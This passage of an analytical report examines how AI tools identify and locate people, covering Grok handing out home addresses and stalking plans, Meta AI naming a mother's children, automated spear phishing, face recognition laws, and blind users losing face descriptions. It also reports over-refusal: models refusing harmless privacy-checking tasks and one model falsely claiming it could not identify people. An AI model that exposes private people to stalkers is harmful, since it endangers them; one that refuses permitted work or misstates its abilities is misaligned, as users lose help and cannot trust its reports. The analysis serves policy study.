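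Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with so few names the true rate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 49%, even if the names were a fair sample of Americans. A wrong answer could also lead a furious person to a family with no connection to the quarrel.

xAI had a rule against this. Its terms of service prohibited violating a person's privacy. But its model card, which promised filters for harmful requests, did not list requests for personal information among them, and whatever filters it had stopped almost nothing in this test. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar prompts.

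Someone without Grok could certainly have used another tool, since Grok was itself using one. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, notes that the published screenshots credited some of the addresses to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. Brokers that run people-search websites sell home addresses for a few dollars or less, and abusers have used them for decades to find victims. Grok's contribution was to read through cluttered and contradictory listings and pick the most likely entry.

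Sherman also asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. Sherman named nobody, so this doesn't show how they would handle a real target. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else one might look. Gemini named four people-search services, along with property, voter and court records. ChatGPT mentioned people-search services only as a category, but named ten when Sherman asked for a list. Sherman prefers ChatGPT's answer because it makes the user take one more step. That seems right, but the step is a single question, and Sherman acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would also lead to these sites.

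### A question about a child in the back seat

In September 2026 Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her two young daughters. On Facebook, Meta's AI suggested that viewers ask, "Who's the child passenger?" When Robins clicked the question, the answer named both daughters, according to *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026). Robins told Dupré that none of her existing posts on the account had made their names public. The AI seemed to have pieced the names together from years of posts, mostly by grandparents and other relatives.

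More suggestions followed, including one about the daughters' ages, which the AI worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements. Another was about where Robins lived. Tech Times UK's *'Are You F\*\*\*ing Kidding Me?'* (2026) reports that the AI combined old posts about her previous homes with newer information, though the video had no location attached. Robins also believed that she had, years before, deleted one of the pictures the AI found, and she couldn't explain how it had survived.

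The AI had a larger role here than in the other cases because it also proposed the target. It may not have needed to recognize a face. A child in Robins's car is probably Robins's child, and the relatives' posts supplied the other details. A rule against naming people from their faces might therefore have made no difference.

Meta replied that the feature uses only information the user already has access to. That does limit the feature, but Robins was the user and can presumably see family posts that a stranger can't, so her experience doesn't show how much a stranger would have learned. Meta's reply also assumes that information is equally exposed whether it is one click away or scattered over ten years of other people's birthday greetings.

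Meta conceded that Robins should not have received the prompts. It said it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the problem, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026). If the fix removed only the suggestions, a user could still type the same question.

Another company's chatbot would have been a poor substitute, because much of what people post on Facebook is visible only to logged-in users, and some of it only to friends. Someone with access could have gone through the posts by hand, perhaps in an evening. Robins could do little alone, because relatives had published most of the information. She planned to take down identifiable pictures of her children and to ask family and friends to do the same.

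### Advice for someone who knows the victim

Abusive partners tend to ask about spying, since they already know their target's name and usually the address. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how well chatbots help people whose partners use technology to monitor or harass them. But abusers seemed to have written some of the questions the researchers collected from Reddit and Quora, including one asking for spyware that would work on a recent iPhone.

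The researchers put such questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots designed for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. All four gave help that an abuser could use. Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of the questions, which probably means four out of six. Of the study's 193 questions, 54 were potentially from abusers, but the researchers graded every model except GPT-4o on a subset of 49, which included only six of those 54.

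The prompt for GPT-4o presented the user as a victim of abuse looking for safe technical solutions, and the researchers used the same setup for Claude. A model told this may treat a question about spyware as a victim's question. The result is still worrying because an abuser can type the same introduction, but it doesn't show how the models respond to an abuser who asks outright. *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (Mehrotra, 2026) apparently covered this study in October, when the versions of GPT-4o and Claude in the study were more than a year and a half old.

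When Futurism asked Grok for advice on stalking, it produced step-by-step plans even without a cover story. The plans named spyware apps to install on the target's phone and computer. Grok also supplied map links to hotels where the user could wait for celebrities.

The abusers' questions came from public forums, so the abusers were already asking other people. Prakash and colleagues cite earlier research on infidelity forums where members trade methods for spying on partners. A chatbot's refusal may still be some help to a victim whose partner is not good with technology, because it denies the partner patient, private advice.

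### A protester in the Moscow metro

The people using the tools in the earlier cases were students, journalists, researchers and a worried mother, but Nikolay Glukhin was targeted by an actual attacker, the Russian state. In August 2019 Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

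In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the applicant argued that police had used face recognition twice, first to identify him from pictures and then to find him with live cameras. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this, noting that the Russian government had not explicitly denied it, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

Software therefore both identified and located Glukhin, and no safeguard stopped it. Without it, police could perhaps have identified him by showing the pictures around, but finding him among millions of metro passengers would have taken a great many officers, which hardly seems worth the effort for a small fine. A refusal by an AI company would have changed nothing, however, because the city had its own cameras and the software to search them.

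### What a fraudster does with a profile

Someone who knew the names of Robins's daughters could send her a convincing fake email from their school. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues measured how well such tailored messages work by emailing 101 volunteers in four groups and counting how many clicked the link.

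| Who wrote the email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and improving it | 56% |

In the automated version, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, built a profile, and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the participants and wrong for 4%.

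With about 25 people per group, the study is too small to show whether AI is slightly better or slightly worse than the experts, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance. Some of that gap may come from better writing rather than personal details, because the control emails were cruder in general. Clicking a link is also only the first step in a fraud, so these rates don't measure how many people would have been defrauded.

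The researchers already had each person's name and email address, so a refusal to identify people would not have hindered this attack, but a limit on gathering personal information could have. A human expert can do the same work just as effectively but needs time for each victim, so that limit would hinder a campaign of ten thousand tailored emails much more than a single email.

### Companies that held back

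Large technology companies were withholding some kinds of face recognition long before chatbots became widespread. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference in 2011 that "we built that technology, and we withheld it" (quoted in Understanding AI). In 2020 Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would stop letting police use their face recognition. In 2021 Facebook closed the system that suggested names for people in users' pictures, and promised to delete the face data of more than a billion people. In 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its face recognition service and withdrew features that guessed a person's emotions, age and gender.

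None of this stopped Clearview AI from building a search engine for strangers' faces. Hoan Ton-That, who started building it around 2017, was no expert in facial recognition and by his own account relied on research that academics had published for anyone to use. His best-known earlier product was a video-sharing app that The New York Times had labeled a phishing scam. Understanding AI concludes that Clearview succeeded because Ton-That had fewer scruples than the heads of the big companies.

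That is a fair description of how Clearview began, but Google's restraint may still have been useful. Nearly a decade passed between Schmidt's remark and the news reports that revealed Clearview in 2020. If Google had released a face search in 2011, using its index of the web, strangers might have been identifying each other from photographs all that time. No one can know how much of the delay was due to Google, because face recognition was also much less accurate in 2011.

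The other companies' decisions concerned different products. Facebook's system mostly identified people to their friends, while Amazon and Microsoft were selling software to police who had their own photo galleries. When those two left that market, police could still buy from specialist vendors such as NEC and IDEMIA, or from Clearview.

PimEyes matters more for stalking, because it sells to the public. It started in Poland in 2017 and searches the open web for pictures of a given face. According to Biometric Update, an OpenAI researcher told The New York Times in 2023 that GPT-4 did not match faces to pictures on the internet as PimEyes does. So when OpenAI held back GPT-4's image features that year, anyone with a credit card could still use PimEyes, which was the stronger tool, at least for finding private people.

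Companies can also change their minds. In February 2026 The New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Meta was developing face recognition for its glasses under the name NameTag and might launch it that year. One memo reportedly described releasing it in a "dynamic political environment", when civil liberties groups would be busy elsewhere. In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that much of the system was already in the glasses' companion app, Meta AI.

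The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports that the app was on more than 50 million phones and had contained much of the code since January. One AI model detected faces, another cropped them, and a third turned them into biometric signatures to compare with a database on the phone. When the system didn't recognize someone, the app was designed to store the cropped face for later processing. Horne (2026) noted at the time, in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, that the feature did not appear to be switched on.

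Meta removed nearly all of this code the day after WIRED's report and would not say why. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, had at first responded that "the feature does not exist". Stone later called it purely exploratory and said Meta had made no final decision.

Meta also declined to say whether it had already built the database of faces. What NameTag could do would depend largely on who was in it. If wearers could add only people they know, NameTag would resemble the face sorting in a private photo library. If the database included everyone with a public Instagram account, NameTag would do much of what I-XRAY did, without a separate search engine or any coding. One fragment left in the app was a link for opening a recognized person's profile, which fits either version.

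### Laws that apply to every supplier

A law can bind companies that don't abstain voluntarily. The strongest American example is the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008. It requires a private company to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face. People can sue over violations, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

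Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit over its photo tagging. A judge approved the deal in February 2021, and the company shut the system down that November. Facebook presented the closure as its own choice, but the timing suggests that the law influenced the decision. OpenAI also had consent laws in mind when it held back GPT-4's image features. Some abstention that looks voluntary may therefore be evidence that legal risk deters companies.

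The law also changed Clearview's business well beyond Illinois, because the company's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union applied nationwide. A separate class action settled in 2025. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the people whose faces it had collected received a claim to 23% of the company's value, which will be worth more if the company does well.

The European Union's AI Act has banned two relevant practices since February 2, 2025. Since August 2 of that year, companies that break the bans have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

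One ban covers AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. It is aimed at the way Clearview built its gallery. The other ban covers police use of live face recognition in public places. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes, but they normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first.

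If Glukhin's case had happened in an EU country, the second ban, on live identification, would have covered only part of it. Police would have broken the ban by using live cameras to find a man who had failed to give notice of a protest, because the offense is far too minor for an exception. But searching a database with pictures from Telegram is not live identification, and the Act regulates such searches without banning them outright. The live ban also applies only to law enforcement, so it does not cover a private person wearing camera glasses in a bar.

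Enforcement is harder when a company has no office in the country. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million under Europe's older privacy law, and the company replied that the law did not apply to it. But the reporter Kashmir Hill told Understanding AI that "Europe basically kicked Clearview out", and she regards this as proof that privacy laws can work. A regulator that fails to collect a fine may still make it very hard for the company to find customers.

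These laws mostly cover faces. They would not have stopped Grok from giving out addresses because, as Dupré explains, the databases behind it generally don't violate US federal privacy law. The Illinois law also doesn't cover writing style or scattered facts, and it exempts government agencies. A broader law could fill some of these gaps. In June 2026 the Massachusetts House unanimously passed a consumer privacy bill that would let people sue companies directly, but it had not become law when The Next Web reported on it.

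### When a refusal moves misuse elsewhere

*Displacement* occurs when an attacker who meets a refusal carries out the misuse with another tool. How likely this is depends mostly on how good the next-best tool is and how hard it is to switch.

| If this were unavailable | An attacker could use | Extra trouble |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that names private people from a face | PimEyes | None, since PimEyes does it better, apart from the fee |
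| Grok's home addresses | A people-search website | Minutes, and perhaps a few dollars |
| Meta AI's answers about a family | The relatives' posts, read by hand | Hours, and access to the posts |
| Glasses that name people on sight | A phone picture and a face search | Minutes, and the target may notice |
| Live cameras across a metro system | Police officers looking for one face | Too much for a minor offense |

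Displacement seems most likely in the top two rows. Other companies already sell the same thing to the public, so one chatbot's refusal can stop only people who don't know about the alternatives or won't make the effort to use them. There may be a fair number of these people, and paying for a face search leaves a record, which may deter a few more. But people also learn about the alternatives from news coverage, such as the December 2025 reports of Grok giving out addresses.

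A supplier's refusal prevents much more misuse when no other supplier has the same data. Meta AI could answer questions about Robins's daughters because Meta holds the family's posts, and a rival chatbot could not easily have answered them. A face database that Meta built from its own accounts would also be hard to replace. PimEyes searches the open web, where many private people barely appear, while Meta has named pictures of an enormous number of them. Meta's decision about NameTag therefore matters more to the general public than a chatbot's decision about whether to name a senator.

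The effect of a supplier's withdrawal also depends on its position in the chain. I-XRAY and Grok were very different products, but both relied on address databases. If those databases closed or required users to prove a good reason for searching, both products, and every similar system, would lose their last step, looking up an address. Face search engines also depend on suppliers. A new Clearview would find it difficult to build its gallery now, because Venmo shut its public feed in 2021 and many other websites have tightened their rules on copying.

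Abstaining also does more good when several companies do it at once. In Dupré's test, three of the four leading chatbots declined to give addresses, but the fourth, Grok, gave them and was free to use. The three refusals would have been more effective if Grok had refused too, but the people-search sites would still have remained. That is why Sherman wants chatbot companies to stop directing users to those sites, and why he mainly blames the brokers.

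These are judgments about incentives. None of the cases documents a person being refused by one tool and then moving to another, so nobody knows what share of would-be attackers switch.

### Attacks that leave no trace

Case reports can't establish that share or how common this kind of misuse is, because there is no count of how often people try to identify someone in order to hurt them. Grok gave a current home address for 10 of 33 names, which measures how often it could answer a journalist. That result would be the same however many stalkers had used Grok that month.

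The cases that become public are also unusual. Students who want to warn people make a video, and journalists write about the chatbot that failed a test rather than the ones that passed, but stalkers don't publicize their methods. Hoda learned how the student had recognized him only because the student explained it publicly. A victim whose stalker turns up at the gym will rarely find out whether the stalker started with a chatbot, a face search or a mutual friend.

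Broader surveys cover technology-enabled abuse in general. Prakash and colleagues cite research finding that more than 85% of US domestic violence workers had helped clients whose partners used technology to abuse them. This shows that such abuse is common, but the figure includes stolen passwords, trackers on cars and threatening messages. It doesn't separate out cases in which the abuser used AI, let alone those in which an AI model supplied a name or address the abuser lacked.

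Withholding identification is meant to prevent attacks, but prevented attacks are the hardest to count. If a man asks a chatbot to name a woman on a tram, is refused and goes home, there is nothing for a reporter to find. Police often examine suspects' phones, so they could improve the record by noting which tools stalkers had used. Developers could report how often users reword a refused request or give up. But a company can't tell from its own logs whether someone gave up or closed the chat and opened PimEyes.

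## Testimony and tests on the legitimate uses that are lost

Blind people were among the first to use GPT-4's ability to describe pictures, and they soon lost part of it. In March 2023 OpenAI began developing Be My AI with Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. The user takes a photograph, hears a description and can ask questions about it. OpenAI reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool until early August. By September it had 16,000 testers, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

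Testers repeatedly asked for information about faces, including their own and those of people they met or saw on social media. Be My Eyes received many emotional messages about this. One tester wrote about how much it meant to get descriptions of family members, some of whom had died.

### How testers lost descriptions of faces

Jonathan Mosen, an early tester who is blind and runs an employment agency, used the tool in a hotel bathroom to find out which dispenser held shampoo and which held conditioner. When a social media caption described a picture only as a happy woman with blond hair, the tool added that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror. Then the app stopped giving him information about people's faces, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy. Mosen was disappointed and felt that he should have the same access to information as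 a sighted person, the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported in 2023.

In September, David Redmond, who wrote about the tool for the charity Vision Ireland, and his colleagues found that the restriction had widened and the tool now rejected every picture that contained a face. It later described one picture for him as showing a young man in a black T-shirt beside a lake, with a small boat and misty mountains behind him. None of these details depended on the man's face, but for about a week the tool would not have given Redmond any of them.

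OpenAI's concern had some basis. Redmond also reports that the tool had once given him a person's name without his asking for it.

On September 18, Be My Eyes responded with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), in which it sympathized with users and warned that the tool might refuse some pictures altogether. The company updated its privacy policy the next morning, and the descriptions of faces returned shortly afterwards. When Redmond asked what had happened, the chief executive confirmed only that the feature was working.

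These accounts are good evidence that blind people value descriptions of faces, but weaker evidence that they need names. The company said explicitly that its statement was not about identification. On AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, one person complained that the tool never described a face completely, and listed questions it could not answer about eyebrows, eyelids and chins. People angry enough to write may also not be typical.

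In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), 83.1% of the 193 people who answered questions about such apps used Be My Eyes in daily life. Most respondents used apps of this kind about once a week or less, and almost 20% used them at least once a day. These figures include calls to human volunteers, so they don't measure how often people want to know about a face.

### What the service allows now

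According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the tool can describe pictures with faces in them but can't identify the people or give detailed information about them. In Illinois it doesn't describe faces at all. Be My Eyes believes that its descriptions comply with the state's biometric privacy law, but it wants to avoid the risk of a lawsuit. Blind people in Illinois have therefore lost a feature that may be legal.

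A user who needs more help can call a sighted volunteer, who can describe a face but usually doesn't know whose it is. Calling a volunteer also isn't clearly better for the privacy of the people in view, because a stranger sees them live and Be My Eyes records the calls, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026).

Allowing descriptions but not names does little for people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness. They can see a face but have trouble telling whose it is, sometimes even when it belongs to a close relative. They need the name, because a description mostly repeats what they can already see.

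### Work that depends on knowing who someone is

Journalists sometimes need to identify people in pictures. In 2018 the investigative group Bellingcat named one of the suspects in the Salisbury nerve agent poisoning as Anatoliy Chepiga, a Russian military intelligence officer, partly by comparing an old passport photograph of him with pictures that British police had released. GPT-4V would have refused to compare them. That would be a small loss to a newsroom, because dedicated software compares faces much more accurately.

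Archives hold many photographs of people whose names nobody recorded. Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website that researchers launched in 2018, uses face recognition to match portraits of unknown soldiers from the American Civil War with portraits of named ones, and people then check the matches. A rule against naming any face would cover these soldiers too, although they died long ago and can't be stalked. Descriptions that don't name anyone are still useful for archival research. According to Truthdig's *How the Blind Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, the blind writer and scholar M. Leona Godin uses Be My AI for research in the New York Public Library's photography collection, although it sometimes makes mistakes.

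In 2022 Ukraine began using Clearview's face search, and officials used it to name dead Russian soldiers and contact their families. This can end a family's uncertainty, but after a wrong match officials could tell a mother that her living son is dead, and critics saw the messages as psychological warfare. A chatbot's refusal to identify people makes little difference here, because naming ordinary soldiers requires searching a gallery of faces. Searches for missing people, which the European Union exempts from its ban on live face recognition by police, also require a gallery.

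Someone who meets a partner or a seller online may want to check that the pictures show that person. A face search can reveal that a fraudster has copied a stranger's photographs. A face search would not have helped a French woman who sent about €830,000 to someone posing as the actor Brad Pitt, because the faked pictures showed Pitt's face and she needed to know who was sending them.

An AI's refusal to identify people can mislead organizations that publish data. Li and colleagues found that many interviewees could still be identified after their names were masked. They could discover this only because the AI agents they used to attack the data did not refuse to name people. If the agents had refused, a careless publisher might have concluded that the interviews were safe to release.

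### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

A user who introduces someone as their sister and then asks about her has already identified her. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how 23 models handle such requests. They introduced a person, animal, object or fictional character to the model with pictures or a written description, then asked about a new picture. Some questions were about recognition, such as whether the person was in the picture. Others were about preferences. For example, they might tell the model what a person likes and dislikes, then ask which of the activities in a picture the person would enjoy most.

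The most evasive model gave evasive answers to 2,237 (30%) of the 7,501 questions about people. All the commercial models except Google's gave such answers, as did one open-weight model. The table shows the average share of questions that each kind of model answered correctly when the question came right after the introduction.

| Type of question | Open-weight models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
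| Preferences of people | 52.8% | 37.0% |
| Recognizing people | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Recognizing animals | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Recognizing objects | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Recognizing characters | 67.3% | 65.3% |

The commercial models did better with animals and objects and worse with people, which suggests that something other than weak visual ability limited their performance. But results varied widely between models, so the comparison of averages is only suggestive. It is still better evidence than the models' own statements that they could not or should not identify people, since such statements can be false, as one from Mistral's model was in the July 2025 picture test.

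The spillover is clearest in the preference questions, because a model can answer them without recognizing a face. The user has described the person's tastes, and the model only has to compare them with what is in the picture.

The count of evasive answers is rough. Kim and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unknown", but a model may answer "Unknown" because it does not know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also often described the picture instead of answering the question, and they did not count those replies. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

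*PriCBMs* (Pei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models refused far more often than older ones on a task meant to protect privacy. Each model saw a picture and had to choose from a fixed list the kinds of private information it contained, as someone might want to know before posting it. Nobody asked the models to name anyone. The table gives the share of pictures in two collections for which the models refused.

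| Model | VISPR | FineViP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 81% | 96% |
| Four models run on the researchers' own computers | 0% | 0% |

The four local models answered every time, but none scored above 45% on either collection on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers' own specialized system scored 82% on both. A person who wants to check holiday pictures for a visible passport number may have to choose between a capable model that usually refuses and a weaker one that often makes mistakes.

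Pei and colleagues suspect that safety mechanisms caused the refusals, but they did not test this. Some of the pictures contain other sensitive material, which could have triggered a different safeguard. They used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, through an online service, so a filter on the service could have caused the refusals rather than the model.

Protecting privacy doesn't seem to require refusal on this scale. Ko and colleagues instructed agents not to link anonymous records to people, and this did little harm to ordinary analyses.

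### Five narrower designs at a family party

Developers could withhold only some identification. Suppose a blind man is at his grandmother's birthday party with forty relatives and ten people he has never met, such as a neighbor and a cousin's new boyfriend. His aunt Rosa waves at him from across the room, and he points his phone in her direction.

| Design | What the phone could tell him |
|---|---|
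| Names for public figures only | Nothing about who she is, unless Rosa is famous |
| Names for contacts who have enrolled | That she is Rosa, if Rosa agreed to this beforehand |
| Description without naming | That a gray-haired woman in a green dress is waving |
| Names for vetted professionals only | Nothing about who she is, since he is at a party and not at work |
| Verification without search | Whether she is Rosa, if he thinks to ask and has a picture of Rosa |

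A tool that named only public figures would not help him identify his family, and it could mislead him. In 2023 OpenAI's policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal told reporters that GPT-4 might invent a name for someone on the verge of fame, or confuse one technology executive with another. It could likewise mistake the boyfriend for a television actor. Deccan Herald reported that Google had a tool for recognizing celebrities that let them opt out, and that OpenAI was considering the same approach. An opt-out helps only people who know about the tool, and somebody still has to decide who counts as a public figure.

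Recognizing only enrolled contacts would suit the party best, but the phone has to scan everyone's face to tell who is enrolled. A careful design would delete those scans immediately, but Meta's NameTag code was designed to keep the faces it failed to recognize.

The software could also give someone the wrong name. If all forty relatives have enrolled, checking the ten strangers against them takes 400 comparisons. The chance of at least one wrong name is 33% if the software makes one false match per thousand comparisons, and 0.04% if it makes one per million. The software therefore has to be as accurate as the best dedicated systems. A relative who had chosen not to enroll would be more likely than a stranger to be misnamed, because relatives tend to look alike.

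The design also depends on what counts as consent. TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026) reports that Meta explored the option of using existing Facebook or Instagram connections. Accepting a friend request ten years ago is not the same as agreeing to face recognition, and someone who has left an abusive partner may still be connected to him. Having Rosa enroll herself with a live scan, which she could later withdraw, would be safer. This would stop a user from enrolling a neighbor with secretly collected photographs. It would also exclude relatives who have died, whom some Be My AI testers particularly wanted described in old pictures.

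A description alone helps a stalker very little, since someone standing in front of a person can usually see the green dress already. At the party, a description is enough for the blind man unless two gray-haired aunts are wearing green. If they are, he can ask who is there, or wait until Rosa speaks and recognize her voice. A description also leaves him dependent on other people, which is part of what blind users hope to avoid.

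Vetting works better for institutions than for individuals. A newsroom or an archive can check how its staff use the tool, though freelancers and amateur historians would probably be left out. Blind people could also be treated as an approved group. Be My Eyes already forbids people who are neither blind nor have low vision from registering as blind or low-vision users, but a rule alone won't stop a stalker who is willing to lie. Requiring medical proof would make the rule harder to evade, but disabled people would then have to prove their disability to use an app, and some blind people could still misuse the tool.

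Verification software only checks whether two faces match. Meta (2025) describes such a system for people who want AI-generated images of themselves. The system compares the pictures they upload with live photographs they took during setup, and deletes the face data within seconds. A dating site could use the same method to check that a user's face matches their profile pictures, but not that they gave their real name.

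The man at the party would have to guess who the woman is before checking, because comparing her with pictures of all forty relatives would amount to a search. A limit of five comparisons a day would prevent most searches of this kind, but he would use up his five early in the party. The limit would not affect a stalker who has already narrowed the candidates to three.

### Who should bear the cost

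The argument for users starts with equal access. One commenter on AppleVis called the restrictions discrimination. Redmond compares the dispute to the rule that taxi drivers must accept guide dogs, which puts a blind person's right to travel above a driver's objection to an animal in the car. Redmond leaves open whether a right to descriptions of faces should outweigh other people's wish not to have AI analyze their faces.

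The comparison is a better argument for describing people than for naming them. A driver knows a dog is in the car, and the inconvenience ends with the journey. A stranger may never learn that someone's glasses have identified them, and can't undo the identification.

Strangers also have reason to distrust the devices. *Wer erkannt wird* (2026), a German blog post, cites a finding by Hamburg's data protection authority that the recording light on Meta's glasses is hard to see in many settings, especially in sunlight. The glasses check whether the light is covered only when a video starts, so a wearer can tape over it afterwards and keep filming. When Meta removed the NameTag code in June 2026, Quintin and Alajaji, writing for the EFF, celebrated the removal as a victory in *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (2026).

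Most people who would use face recognition in glasses are not blind. Koever (2026), in *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* ("Meta has not developed an aid for the blind"), puts worldwide sales of Meta's AI glasses at more than 7 million. MacRumors (2026) reports that Meta planned internally in 2025 to offer NameTag first to people at a conference for the blind and then to the general public, though the conference release never happened. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, again mentioned visually impaired people in July 2026 as one group the technology could serve. Their needs are real, but they can't justify giving the same ability to millions of sighted customers.

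Equal access also doesn't require a tool that names strangers. A sighted guest at the party recognizes Rosa but doesn't know the caterer's name. To match that, a user needs descriptions of everyone and names for people they already know, which descriptions and enrolled contacts would largely provide. This seems the fairest division, although the caterer would still have to accept a brief scan.

Much of the burden of getting consent currently falls on the blind user. The terms of Be My Eyes require anyone who intentionally submits a picture of other people to guarantee that each of them has agreed to have their face processed. A sighted person would struggle to keep that promise at a party with fifty other guests, and a blind person may not even know who is in the frame.

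Other people's misuse of smart glasses also burdens blind users. Karina Henseleit, an adviser on disability and participation who has been blind from birth, uses hers to check her reflection for stains on her clothes. In a podcast quoted in *Wer erkannt wird*, she said she is now unsure when to wear them. Another guest said that everyone who wears such glasses is currently under suspicion. A recording light that nobody can hide, and proof that the glasses can't name strangers, would protect the people around her and make it easier for her to wear them.
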